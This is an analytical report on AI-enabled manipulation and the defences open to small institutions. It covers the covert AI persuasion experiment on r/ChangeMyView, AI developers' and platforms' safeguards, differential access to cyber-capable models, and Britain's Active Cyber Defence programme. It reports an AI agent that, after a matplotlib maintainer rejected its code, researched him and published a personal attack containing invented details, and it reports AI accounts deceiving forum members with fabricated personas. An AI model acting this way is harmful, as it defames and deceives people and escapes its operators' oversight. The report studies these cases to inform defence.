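In the draft, the personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the ones modelled on past winners 9%, compared with about 3% for ordinary members. The widely repeated claim that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people comes from these figures.

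The comparison among the three kinds of reply is more reliable than the comparison with humans, because posts were assigned to them at random. It gives little sign that the profiling helped. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 160 posts, and a one-point difference between them is well within the noise. Human members choose which posts to answer and when, and many write only a line or two, so the 3% describes typical behaviour on the forum, not what a person would achieve on the same posts with the same effort. A delta also records only what someone was willing to say in public just after reading a reply, and there was no follow-up to see whether the new opinion lasted. Controlled studies can measure persuasion better, but the Zurich experiment shows that the replies worked in a real forum where nobody had agreed to take part.

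Accounts of the study give different totals. News reports counted 1,783 comments, while the draft lists 1,061 posts that received a reply and analyzes 478 of them. The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which removed more than half of the sample. The 1,783 figure counts comments instead of posts, so it probably includes further replies in the same threads and perhaps some early tests. It is the relevant figure for how much AI text the forum received. The evidence on persuasiveness comes from the 478 posts, and the deletions are another reason to treat it with caution, because the remaining posts may differ from the deleted ones.

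Reddit's filters removed 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts (62%) during the study. This made almost no difference to the outcome, because the 13 accounts still active at the end were enough to finish the experiment. The removals did not help the moderators either. Reddit's filters remove accounts for many reasons, mostly spam, so a volunteer cannot tell from a string of removals that one group is behind the accounts.

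The moderators learned of the study in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them. The researchers had included disclosure after the event in the plan they submitted for ethical review. The draft reports that members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forum's rules bar members from accusing one another of bad faith and expect them to report suspicions privately instead.

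The moderators complained to the university and, on 26 April, told members what had happened. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules and to inform participants as far as possible, but its advice wasn't binding. The researchers had then switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to stop publication, reasoning that the risks were small and the findings important. The researchers dropped their plans to publish after a public outcry, and Reddit banned the remaining accounts and threatened legal action.

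No money changed hands, so the harm is hard to measure. The moderators spent weeks on the complaint and the aftermath. Some members had argued or sympathised with a survivor of sexual violence who did not exist. Everyone on the forum now has reason to wonder whether the next persuasive stranger is real, which is a particular problem for a forum where strangers come to persuade one another.

### An agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer

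Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Programmers download it more than 100 million times a month, and volunteers maintain it. By early 2026 the volunteers were receiving so many AI-written contributions that they required a human who understood the changes to take responsibility for any new code.

In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to speed up one operation. The account belonged to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, running on a framework named OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The maintainers had reserved the task as an easy first job for human newcomers, and the agent's website identified it as an AI agent.

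Within hours the agent published a blog post criticizing Shambaugh by name and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. The agent had gone through his past contributions to the project, and it accused him of prejudice, insecurity and guarding his territory. The post mixed real details with invented ones. In his own blog post, Shambaugh said the agent was trying to bully its way into widely used software by attacking his reputation.

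This case fits the definition of manipulation less neatly than the other two, because the agent never hid that it was an AI. But the agent did try to change a decision about code through a personal attack that had nothing to do with the code. As in the fraud example, AI reduced the effort involved, since few people would bother to research and write such an attack over a rejected patch of a few lines.

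The project's defences kept the code out. Noticing the attack took no skill, because the agent had posted the link itself. But Shambaugh had no way to find out whose agent it was. Matplotlib's rules apply to its contributors, and the post was on the agent's own site. Shambaugh's main remedy was to write a public reply and ask the owner to come forward.

The agent later published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects. About a week after the attack, its operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously. The operator described the agent as a kind of social experiment to see whether it could find and fix faults in scientific software, and said that it received only very short messages day to day. By this account, nobody told the agent to write the attack, and nobody read it before the agent published it. The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which described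 it as a programming god and included instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down when it was right.

How far the agent acted alone remains in dispute. Shambaugh thought it most likely that it had, partly because the account worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack about eight hours in. That is good evidence that software did the work, but weaker evidence about who had the idea, because an operator could have sent one angry sentence and left the agent to do the rest. The operator's denial doesn't settle the question either, because the operator is anonymous and has an obvious interest in appearing uninvolved. Some observers suspected a publicity stunt from the start.

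The most plausible reading seems to be a middle one, in which the operator didn't order an attack on the maintainer but wrote a character that never backs down and then stopped watching it. The operator would then be responsible in much the way the owner of a badly trained dog is, and whether the agent was "really" autonomous would matter less than who could have stopped it.

The incident took up Shambaugh's time and left a hostile article about him online that search engines and other AI systems may keep finding. Some readers who saw only the agent's post sided with the agent. Within a few days, the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and published a second false account of him, attributing to him several quotations that an AI tool had made up. Ars Technica retracted its article.

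### Which defences were missing and which failed

These three cases are useful for comparing what the institutions had to work with. They don't show how common such manipulation is, since each became known only because somebody talked, and an unknown number of others may have gone unreported.

| Defence | Air district | r/ChangeMyView | matplotlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Staff spotted odd messages but had no tool that could judge the text | Reddit removed 21 of 34 accounts; the moderators had nothing of their own | Unnecessary, as the agent was openly an AI |
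| Identity check | None on emailed comments | None beyond opening an account | None on the agent's operator |
| Staff time | Enough to contact 172 people out of more than 20,000 | Volunteers only | Volunteers only |
| Someone to appeal to | Attorney general and prosecutors, with no announced result | Reddit and the university, which acted after the study had ended | Nobody with clear authority over the operator |

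The defence the air district lacked was an identity check. More staff would have helped only a little, since the team did follow up by email and 97% of the people it wrote to never answered. An email asking whether you sent an email is easy to ignore, and by now most people have been taught to ignore it. A better detector would not have settled much either. At best it could have shown that AI wrote a letter, but the board needed to know whether the resident had agreed to it.

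The forum had more protection on paper than the other two institutions. Reddit, which hosts it, has professional detection, the forum's rules already banned the conduct, and the people responsible worked for a university with an ethics committee. All three protections failed. Reddit's filters removed accounts without alerting the moderators, the rule relied on someone noticing violations, and the committee could only advise. The smallest missing safeguard may have been a message from Reddit telling the moderators that it was removing an unusual number of accounts active on their forum. Small communities benefit little from a large platform's better detection if the platform doesn't share its findings.

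Matplotlib lacked anyone to appeal to. Shambaugh knew within hours what had attacked him and why. The project's volunteers would have welcomed staff time, but even a full-time moderator could not have taken down a page on someone else's site or found its anonymous owner. The closest thing to an identity check was the rule requiring a human behind each contribution, which kept the agent's code out but could not control what the agent did next.

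In all three cases, the clearest information came from the side that did the manipulating. Klink took credit for the email campaign in a trade magazine, the Zurich researchers wrote to the moderators, and the agent linked to its own attack. If Klink had not wanted to advertise, the air district would have had only five replies and a suspicion. If the researchers had had no disclosure step to complete, the forum's moderators would not have had even a suspicion.

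## The case for safeguards at AI developers and large platforms

Reddit could see far more of the Zurich experiment than the moderators of r/ChangeMyView could, and that difference is the best reason to put safeguards at AI developers and large platforms. A charity that receives a fake invoice sees one polite email, while its mail provider can see the same message go to ten thousand inboxes. A social platform can see forty accounts sign up in the same hour and then agree with one another.

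Large firms also have specialist staff, whose work can protect many people at once. Suppose it takes an hour to set up a protection on an organisation's email. If each of the roughly 400,000 nonprofits that relied on Microsoft's free licences did this itself, it would take about 200 working years in total, and many would never get round to it. Microsoft could do it once by changing a default. Similarly, a developer that trains its model to refuse a type of scam protects people who have never heard of that scam.

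The companies that supply an attacker with a model, a mail account or a domain name might also be able to make each attempt more expensive, which a small institution can't do.

### Proposals against AI swarms

The most detailed plan for defending online discussion this way comes from Schroeder and colleagues, who warned about swarms of AI agents. They aim to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, but don't expect to stop them all. They doubt that platforms will act voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users who can't recognise bots can't leave in protest. They would therefore make the defences compulsory, with public audits, and remove non-compliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets. They accept that a government could abuse these powers to punish platforms selectively.

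Schroeder and colleagues mainly propose constant monitoring of live traffic. The monitors would look for coordination between accounts and ignore what the posts say, so nobody would have to rule on what is true. Attackers can respond by varying their wording and timing. In *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), interviewees in Taiwan and India described an early version of this, in which campaigns use AI to reword a message so that the copies look like different people's posts. To prepare for such tricks, Schroeder and colleagues would test detectors against simulated swarms on artificial networks. Genuine campaigns may be a harder problem, because a residents' association that asks forty members to write about a planned shelter produces much the same burst of similar posts as a swarm.

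Platforms would also offer an optional "AI shield" that labels posts a swarm probably wrote, briefly explains the label and lets users hide the posts. The scoring could run locally to protect privacy, and pooled user feedback could give early warning of new campaigns. But swarms could file false reports to clear their own posts and bury their opponents'.

To strengthen identity checks, Schroeder and colleagues favour passkeys (login keys stored on a device, which replace passwords), cryptographic certificates and reputations that carry over between services. People could still post anonymously after verification, but would have to verify again from time to time so that hijacked accounts lose their value. They also suggest a symbolic subscription fee. A one-dollar fee would cost the operator of 10,000 accounts $10,000, but a small forum may have only one bot, and a dollar won't deter the bot's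 owner. A town could hardly charge residents to comment on its plans.

They also want an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, nonprofits and international bodies. It would set common standards of evidence, give approved researchers a protected place to study data, and publish verified incident reports that national regulators could act on.

One less prominent proposal would require companies to say promptly when they flag an account for signs of coordination, and to give wrongly flagged users a way to object. This might have given r/ChangeMyView's moderators the warning they lacked.

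The table below applies each proposal to a volunteer forum, a town's comment inbox and a phone line.

| Proposal | Small forum | Town's comment inbox | Phone line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for coordination | Only if a large company hosts the forum and shares what it finds | No, because the letters don't pass through a social platform | No |
| User-side shields | Perhaps, if the scoring runs on members' own devices, though it would have little to compare | Unlikely, for the same reason | No |
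| Identity measures | Yes, if the forum's software can accept proof issued elsewhere | Only if the town replaces email with a web form | No |
| Observatory | After the event, if somebody reports it | After the event, if somebody reports it | Only if it also collects reports of calls |
| Disclosure of flagged accounts | Yes, on a hosted forum | No | No |

Schroeder and colleagues set out to protect public debate on social media, so the almost empty phone column is not a failing of their plan. The forum column is a bigger problem for it. They expect distrust to push some people out of public feeds and into private groups and smaller communities, which may have better norms. Those people would be leaving the places where detectors work best.

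### Rules that depend on size

The European Union's Digital Services Act already places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess the risks their services create, including deliberate manipulation through fake or automated accounts, then act to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

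Small services have far fewer obligations. Anyone who hosts users' posts commercially must offer a way to report illegal content and explain how moderation works. But the Act exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets from most of the additional platform duties, such as running a formal complaints system. This is sensible, since a yearly audit would force a forum with two moderators to close. The exemption reduces the forum's work but doesn't require larger companies to share detectors or warnings with it. Ordinary email and private messages don't count as platforms under the Act, so the heaviest duties don't cover the charity's or the town's inbox either.

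The White House accord on AI of September 2026 also works through large companies. Its signatories can make promises only about their own products, so a small service benefits to the extent that those products become safer. The accord cannot bind a developer elsewhere that releases a model without safeguards.

### Where the protection runs out

An attacker refused by one developer can download an open-weight model instead, and the best of these are only months behind the leading closed models. Developers guard their models most closely against use in hacking. Even there, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would match the strongest model Anthropic was then holding back. It warned that some of them could release theirs without safeguards.

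Fraud doesn't require anything close to the strongest model. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the computing power needed to repeat known campaigns with small open models, including a Brexit disinformation campaign and a business email scam that cost companies millions. Nearly all would run easily on consumer hardware. Ten second-hand chips, which cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would exceed the highest estimate. Puri assumed that models of this size write well enough for the job, which was not fully proven but looks safer as small models improve. Puri also found that ordinary uses, such as sorting out spam or transcribing customer calls, need more computing power than the campaigns do. A hardware limit low enough to stop fraudsters would therefore also stop many businesses.

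Safeguards may also work less well in languages such as Hausa or Nepali, because developers have the most text and the most testers in English and a few other major languages. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants, and found that AI was already helping propagandists work across languages and avoid detection. Their interviews also suggest that legal and reputational risks provide some protection independent of developers. Influencers and consultants in India often made their use of AI obvious to reduce those risks, though a foreign operator with no reputation to lose has less reason to be careful.

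Developers also have a harder time blocking deception than hacking. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and professionals who need that help can apply for an exemption. Most customers never notice the restriction. A developer couldn't do the same with persuasive letters or friendly emails about payments, because a large share of its customers want them. The company would have to judge each request by its purpose, which a fraudster can lie about, as the Zurich researchers did.

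Some manipulation doesn't go through a platform at all. The letters to the air district came by email. Cloned voices arrive by phone, and a town's web form may be protected only by a puzzle that an AI agent can solve.

Despite these objections, a partial defence still raises attackers' costs, which is all that Schroeder and colleagues promised. How much it helps depends on which cost goes up. In the earlier example, a rise from 50 cents to $5 per attempt would protect the community club, where a thief can expect to make $3 per attempt, but not the ten-person charity, where the thief can expect $20. Safeguards in AI models probably can't produce even that rise. A criminal who spends $5,000 on second-hand chips and writes a million messages with them pays half a cent per message for hardware, and a developer's refusals can't push the price of text much above that. Refusals do deter criminals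 who lack the patience or skill to run their own model, and there may be many of them.

Attackers can download some AI models, but they have to get email accounts, domain names, phone numbers and bank accounts from companies that can demand identification, limit how many each customer gets, and shut them down. Safeguards at those companies should therefore hold up better than safeguards in the models, even though AI developers get more attention.

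### Giving selected defenders strong AI first

Developers can also choose who gets a powerful model first. The name for this is differential access, and IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes three approaches to it, for models with increasing ability to carry out cyberattacks:

- **Promote access.** If the model adds little risk, the developer opens it to everyone, or goes further and encourages defenders to adopt it with early access or money.
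- **Manage access.** If the risk is moderate, the developer checks who is applying and sorts them into tiers. A major software supplier might get a version with few restrictions, a small security firm a more limited one, and everyone else the ordinary product.
- **Deny by default.** If the model could give a minor criminal the abilities of a national intelligence service, only a few closely monitored defenders get it.

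Even in the strictest case, IAPS wants some defenders to have access to strong models, because attackers may steal one or build their own. Without that access, defenders would face those attackers without ever having worked with such a model.

Under this scheme, developers choose defenders by how securely they can use the model and how much depends on them. Small institutions do badly on both. The framework's example of managed access to a risky system excludes small businesses and the general public, among others. The framework acknowledges that tiered access could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and recommends favouring organisations whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and firms that run security for many clients.

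In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. They included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In June Anthropic added companies and nonprofits from more than 15 countries, many in power, water and health care. It chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The programme wasn't meant for local charities or town halls, where an attack could not affect that many people.

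OpenAI runs a similar scheme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how OpenAI vets security researchers and organisations, and how it gave those it approved a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for finding bugs and studying malicious software. Meanwhile, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. Axios is concerned that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, and can make money from the decision. Governments can also intervene, as the US government did in 2026 when it issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5, the Preview's successor. By August, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to more customers.

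Access has since become much wider. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, announced a $35 million fund for open-source software. In October it moved to three tiers of access, with the strictest reserved for testing systems such as power grids. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to nonprofits, universities, government teams and individuals on paid plans, so a volunteer who maintains matplotlib could apply. The company aims to decide on applications within two days. In November, public bodies in the United States also gained access through a part of Amazon's cloud built for government work.

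So access is no longer limited to the largest organizations, but applicants still need some existing competence. Applicants for Defense Access must already protect their accounts with two-factor authentication, and from 15 December 2026 it must be a kind that resists phishing. That is reasonable, since a thief who took over an approved account would get the model too. But most of the British businesses in the figures that Murphy and Stone cite didn't use two-factor authentication. Applicants also have to describe their security work, and a charity with ten staff may not do any. If it has the money, it could hire a security firm, which can get separate approval to use Claude for its clients.

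### What a fixed flaw does for a small institution

The better argument for these programmes is that small institutions can benefit without taking part. Almost everyone depends on the same browsers, operating systems and free software components, so a single repair to one of them can protect millions of users. During testing, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times the number an earlier Claude model had found in version 148, according to the technology site Techzine. Firefox normally updates itself, so a charity that uses it would have received those repairs without needing to know about Project Glasswing.

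The search for security flaws has gone very well. Some of the Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). At one of them, the consultancy Booz Allen, one analyst reviewed eight working systems in twelve days, which would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

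Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's own scans of important software projects found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but people had time to check only about 6,000. At that pace, checking the rest would take nearly two more years, even if the model found nothing new. Someone then has to write the repairs, and many maintainers of free software are volunteers. When Anthropic (2026) announced a longer-term programme for infrastructure and open-source software in October, it wrote of Glasswing that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The programme offers free scans to open-source projects and sends engineers to help the operators of power, water and transport systems. Help from engineers is closer to what a small water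 utility needs than access to a model would be.

A security fix also helps only once it is installed. Browsers update themselves, but the software behind a charity's website may go without updates because the volunteer who maintained it has left. Most businesses in the same British figures had no policy of installing security updates promptly. Those that don't install a fix can end up worse off, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then look for anyone still running the old one. AI also speeds up that comparison. Releasing fixes faster therefore helps institutions whose software updates automatically, but may harm others unless someone installs the updates.

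None of this deals with deception directly. The fake invoice fooled a person, and the emails to the air district arrived through an inbox that was working as designed. IAPS's framework has the same gap. It lists tricking people alongside exploiting software flaws as offensive abilities for getting into a system, but the defensive ability it pairs with them covers only writing safer code and fixing flaws and bad settings.

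Giving defenders a head start works for hacking because the ability to find deep software flaws is still scarce, so a lead of a few months gives them time to make repairs. But tools that can write a convincing email are already widely available, and defenders have no equivalent repair to make. An assistant that reads a charity's invoices and warns about changed bank details would be useful, but a developer has no reason to restrict it, and the charity could use one today if someone set it up.

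The programmes do help with frauds that begin with a break-in. An earlier repair might have kept criminals out of the printing company's mailbox if they had entered through a flaw in its mail software, but it would not have helped if an employee had typed the password into a fake login page.

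## The case for national services that protect without being asked

Companies choose which defenders get their best tools, and they rarely prioritize a charity with ten staff. A national service can cover everyone in a country, including people who have never heard of it. The best-documented attempt is Britain's Active Cyber Defence programme. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has run it since 2016.

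### Protection as the default

Ian Levy (2016), then the NCSC's technical director, explained the programme at its launch in the blog post *Active Cyber Defence*. He called the usual advice not to click on anything in an email unless you trust it "dumb", because most people can't read the technical headers that show where a message came from and have no other way to judge. He wrote that begging people and businesses to do better obviously didn't work, and he wanted default settings to protect the British public without their knowledge, with an easy way to opt out.

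The programme focused on cheap, automated attacks sent in large numbers and left carefully targeted ones to specialists. The government tested the measures on its own departments before asking others to adopt them.

In *Active cyber defence for the UK* (Civil Service Quarterly, 2018), Ciaran Martin, then head of the NCSC, gave an economic reason for the state to step in. When a criminal impersonates the tax office, HMRC, the office loses almost nothing, because people still have to pay their taxes. The victims lose money but have no control over HMRC's email settings. *UK Active Cyber Defence*, a King's College London evaluation (Stevens, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), suggested that the programme's results could count as a public good, like street lighting. Markets supply public goods badly because it is hard to charge the people who benefit. The evaluation described a free security product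 as a more doubtful case, because somebody still has to choose to install it.

### Forged emails, fake sites and bad links

Suppose a criminal emails a million people about a tax refund and puts an hmrc.gov.uk address in the "from" line. Email's basic design lets a sender type any address there. With DMARC in place, each recipient's mail server works through these steps:

1. It looks up the list, published by the owner of the sending domain, of servers allowed to send that domain's mail. This standard is called SPF.
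2. It looks for a digital signature on the message and checks it against a key that the signing domain publishes. This standard is called DKIM.
3. It compares the domain that passed either check with the domain in the "from" line. A criminal can pass both checks for a domain they own while showing the reader HMRC's name, so DMARC requires a match.
4. If nothing matches, it follows the instruction that HMRC has published, which can be to deliver the message anyway, treat it as suspect or reject it.
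5. It sends HMRC a report on the mail that used its name.

According to HMRC's *Combating phishing* (2016), criminals sent half a billion emails in 2015 that claimed to come from its main domain. HMRC cut the number by 300 million in 2016 as it brought in DMARC, and that November it applied the full protection to the domain. The cut was about 60% if criminals tried as often in 2016 as in 2015. Its cause is clearer than that of the programme's other results, because the receiving server refuses the message under a rule that HMRC set. But the figure doesn't show how many people still fell for tax scams, since HMRC expected criminals to switch to other, less convincing addresses.

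Some criminals invented gov.uk domain names that no real body used, so nobody had published a DMARC rule for them. The NCSC built a workaround. ITPro's *NCSC hails successful proprietary anti-phishing technique* reports that the workaround blocked 429,908 emails in four months. About 15% of them came on a single day, from one campaign that posed as an aviation organisation with a gov.uk address.

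DMARC can block a forged email without the recipient doing anything, but somebody at the impersonated organisation has to set the rule. The NCSC's sixth annual report, *Active Cyber Defence*, shows how much this matters. In one 30-day period, criminals sent 83 million emails in the names of 15 ministerial departments, and DMARC blocked 99.6% of them. It blocked only 25% of emails sent in the names of health bodies. At the end of 2022, 17% of Britain's 3,000 richest charities had a strict DMARC rule, as did 9% of a sample of 1,000 English schools.

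The takedown service removes fake and malicious websites. Netcraft, a private company working for the NCSC, searches automatically for malicious sites hosted in Britain and for sites anywhere that imitate the British government, then asks the hosting company to remove them. The host can refuse, but Levy found that asking was "surprisingly effective". Government departments don't need to sign up. The public can also forward suspicious emails. In 2022 they sent in 7.1 million reports, which led to the removal of 72,000 malicious web addresses, though Netcraft had already found most of the reported sites by other means.

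Criminals host some scams on hijacked websites whose owners are victims too, and a club's neglected site could easily be one of them. Think Digital Partners' *High volume commodity attacks affect people's everyday lives* (2018) reports that in the first year, criminals had hijacked 1,719 British sites to host scams posing as the government.

If someone clicks the link anyway, a filtering name service can still block the site. Before a browser can open a site such as refunds-dvla.co.uk, a real scam address that imitated the driver licensing agency, it has to get the site's numerical address from a name service. The filtering service checks the name against a list of known malicious ones and, if it finds a match, doesn't supply the address. The same check can stop malicious software from contacting its controller.

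A new malicious site gets through until someone lists it, so in 2022 the operators began looking for suspicious patterns, such as misspelt brands, in newly seen domain names. In two months this blocked more than 20,000 names that none of the service's other sources had listed.

The NCSC's own version, Protective DNS, is mainly for public bodies. It covered about 1,200 organisations by the end of 2022, including a group of town and parish councils that joined that February. In 2025 the NCSC and the telecoms company BT launched Share and Defend, which blocks dangerous sites for internet users generally, including households, using public reports, commercial intelligence and takedown records, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC and BT block a billion dangerous clicks*.

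### Results from 2016 to 2026

The programme's most quoted result is the fall in Britain's share of the world's visible phishing sites, from 5.3% in June 2016 to 3.1% in November 2017. That is a drop of about two-fifths, which Rob Wilkinson of the security company Smoothwall understated when he called it "only a 2% reduction" in the trade magazine Professional Security. The share kept falling, to 1.7% in December 2022, and Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) now puts it at 1–2%.

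But Britain's share of the world's phishing sites can fall because phishing grows elsewhere. If the world total had risen by 71% between June 2016 and November 2017, Britain would have hosted as many sites at the end as at the start. Netcraft removed 121,479 phishing addresses in Britain in the first year and 113,457 in 2021, a fall of only 7%. The number then dropped by about a third in 2022, to 77,471. Much of the fall in share up to 2021 therefore probably came from growth in other countries, though these counts also depend on how hard Netcraft looked.

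The NCSC says it cannot directly attribute the trend to takedowns, but it claims to have made Britain a less attractive place to host scams. Some criminals may have moved abroad. Levy once joked, "My job is not to beat cybercrime. It's to send it to France". Stevens and colleagues defend the idea, arguing that criminals will have fewer places to go if one country after another cleans up its own networks. In the meantime, a page hosted abroad can fool someone in Leeds just as well, so the share is a better measure of how convenient Britain is for criminals than of how safe British people are.

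How long fake government sites stayed up is better evidence, because criminals can't improve that figure by moving abroad. It fell from 42 hours to 10 in the first year, but the figures published since then don't form a consistent series. Martin's article, from about the same time, gave an average of 27 hours falling to less than one. The NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 5th Year* gives a median of 14 hours for government-themed phishing in 2021, five hours shorter than in 2020. These measures probably differ, since some may count single pages and others whole campaigns. If they were the same, sites would have lasted almost twice as long in 2020 as in 2017. Netcraft now says that more than half of all phishing addresses disappear within an hour, but it is the contractor describing its own work.

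Takedown totals are even harder to interpret. The service removed about 700,000 campaigns in 2020, 2.7 million in 2021 and 1.8 million in 2022. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*, a summary of the NCSC's 2025 annual review, gives 1.2 million, and Netcraft gives the same figure for the year to 2026. A fall could mean fewer scams or less success in finding them, but the NCSC thinks criminals gave up on scams that were being removed too quickly to make money. Takedowns of fake cryptocurrency investments, which typically survived only an hour, fell by three-quarters between 2021 and 2022. Cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022, but those takedowns had been falling since January 2021, which supports the NCSC's explanation.

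Counts of blocked clicks are the weakest evidence for these services. Share and Defend blocked almost a billion attempts to reach malicious sites in its first months, or about 14 for every person in Britain. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts*, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, called the results a sign that Britain was becoming a "hard target". But nobody knows how many of those attempts would have ended in a theft. Each block is a refused request for an address, and software can make the same request thousands of times. In 2022 the NCSC found that a single phone infected with malicious software called Flubot could often make more than 20,000 blocked requests a day.

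The main problem with services that organisations must sign up for is a selection effect, a difference caused by who joins. Among schools that used Mail Check, the NCSC's tool for setting up DMARC, 41% had a strict rule, compared with 9% of the wider sample. Members of Early Warning, which alerts organisations to signs of attack on their networks, left a risky remote-access service exposed for 19.7 days on average, compared with 49.3 days for non-members. Both tools probably helped, but a school that signs up for a security service is likely to be better organised to start with.

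### Out of the programme's reach

Levy conceded in his launch post that DMARC would not stop lookalike domains. By the end of the first year, criminals were registering these domains, keeping harmless content on them for a few weeks and then switching to a scam. This defeats any filter that flags only new domains. Netcraft looks for imitations of HMRC, but it has no reason to look for imitations of the firm that prints a charity's leaflets. A fake invoice may not even involve a website to take down. The NCSC's figures list one takedown for business email compromise in 2021 and one in 2022.

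Phone calls are almost as hard for these services to stop. A name service can't check a call in a cloned voice, because the call has no domain name to look up. The takedown service removed 144 scam phone numbers in 2021 and one in 2022, out of millions of takedowns. At the end of 2021 the NCSC gave lower priority to its work on SS7, the signalling system that connects phone networks, although it helped set up a register that protects the sender names on text messages.

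The NCSC leaves out honest-looking accounts partly on principle. Levy promised that the filter would consider only whether a site posed a security threat, not what people read there. Without that limit, an intelligence agency would be judging opinions. Privacy groups had already nicknamed the plan the "Great British Firewall". Stevens and colleagues thought the label misleading but the concern behind it legitimate. The takedown team does deal with pages that copy a known brand, including 5,277 cases on Facebook in 2022, but that work doesn't cover a bot that poses as an invented neighbour on a residents' forum. And where a government runs fake accounts itself, as Uganda's did, residents have good reason not to want a national filter.

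### The argument for leaving protection to the market

The strongest argument against broad state provision comes from the NCSC itself. *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0* says the NCSC should concentrate on gaps in the commercial market and on work where being part of GCHQ gives it a unique advantage. ITPro's *NCSC Active Cyber Defence 2.0 refresh looks to tailor services* reports that the NCSC also plans to hand over most successful new services to another public body or a private company within three years. On these grounds, it closed two of its best-known free tools, Mail Check and Web Check, on 31 March 2026. Web Check scanned organisations' websites for common faults.

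There are good reasons for this. Both tools date from 2017, and companies have since started selling products that do both jobs and more. Specialists who maintain a website scanner have less time for work that needs secret intelligence, which no company can do. A free government product also makes it hard for anyone to sell a better one. And some of the subsidy went to bodies that could pay. At the end of 2022, Mail Check's users included 131 central government bodies and 302 local authorities, alongside 410 charities.

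Privacy is another reason. Stevens and colleagues asked whether organisations outside government would want a "black box" scanning their sites and reporting to GCHQ. They preferred scans run by a body such as the Charity Commission, which regulates charities. Buying from a company also avoids involving GCHQ.

Perhaps the best argument is that Mail Check and Web Check never met the programme's original aim, because they helped only people who had time to use them. When the NCSC moved both tools to a new website in 2022, it first asked users to transfer their own domains. Many didn't, often for lack of time, so NCSC staff did it for them. The table shows how much work each service requires from a small institution.

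| Service | Whom it covers | What a small institution has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown | People who might visit fake government sites, or malicious sites hosted in Britain | Nothing |
| Share and Defend | Customers of participating internet providers | Nothing |
| Protective DNS | Mainly public bodies | Join and send its network's address requests through the service |
| Early Warning | Any UK organisation with a domain name or fixed internet address | Sign up and act on alerts |
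| Mail Check and Web Check (closed) | Public bodies, schools, charities and a few others | Sign up, prove it owned its domains and fix the faults |

### What users were told, and what it costs them

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* (2025) reported that the NCSC had told users to find commercial replacements before the closing date. The NCSC published a buyer's guide describing useful features, such as a full inventory of an organisation's internet-facing systems, risk analysis, and reports that staff can share. It also pointed users to Check Your Cyber Security, a simpler free service that includes basic email checks.

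Mail Check had already lost its most useful part on 24 March 2025, when it stopped processing DMARC reports, the summaries that show who is sending mail in an organisation's name. dmarcian's *NCSC DMARC Changes* (2025) estimates that this affected 17,000 organisations. dmarcian sells a replacement, so it benefits from a high estimate. The NCSC counted only 2,452 user organisations at the end of 2022, and a sevenfold rise since then would be surprising.

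The reports matter because a strict DMARC rule can block an organisation's own mail. A charity may send newsletters through one company, donation receipts through another and event tickets through a third. Unless it has authorised each of them, a "reject" rule will stop its own fundraising appeals. The expense is in finding all the senders first, since the rule is free to publish.

There seems to be no standard price for a replacement. *NCSC Mail Check switched off*, a page by another seller, Blankitt, says Blankitt's pricing is low enough that most public bodies can buy without a long procurement process. That tells a parish council little, since the main legal thresholds for public contracts are above £100,000. The time is easier to estimate. If each affected organisation spent one day comparing products, the total would be about 11 working years using the NCSC's count of users, or 75 using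 dmarcian's.

The NCSC's 2022 research fits poorly with its later position. It found that small organisations wanted security tools but had little confidence in commercial ones, because no authority told them which were good. Bulk scanning data cost about £100,000 and came in a form meant for technical staff. Free versions were mostly trials, which small organisations said they wouldn't use without someone to explain the results. The research covered scans for security flaws, not email, and the market may have improved since. The NCSC also kept the free service it built in response. But it said at the time that it could not feasibly vet so many products, and a buyer's guide that lists features leaves a charity to do the vetting itself.

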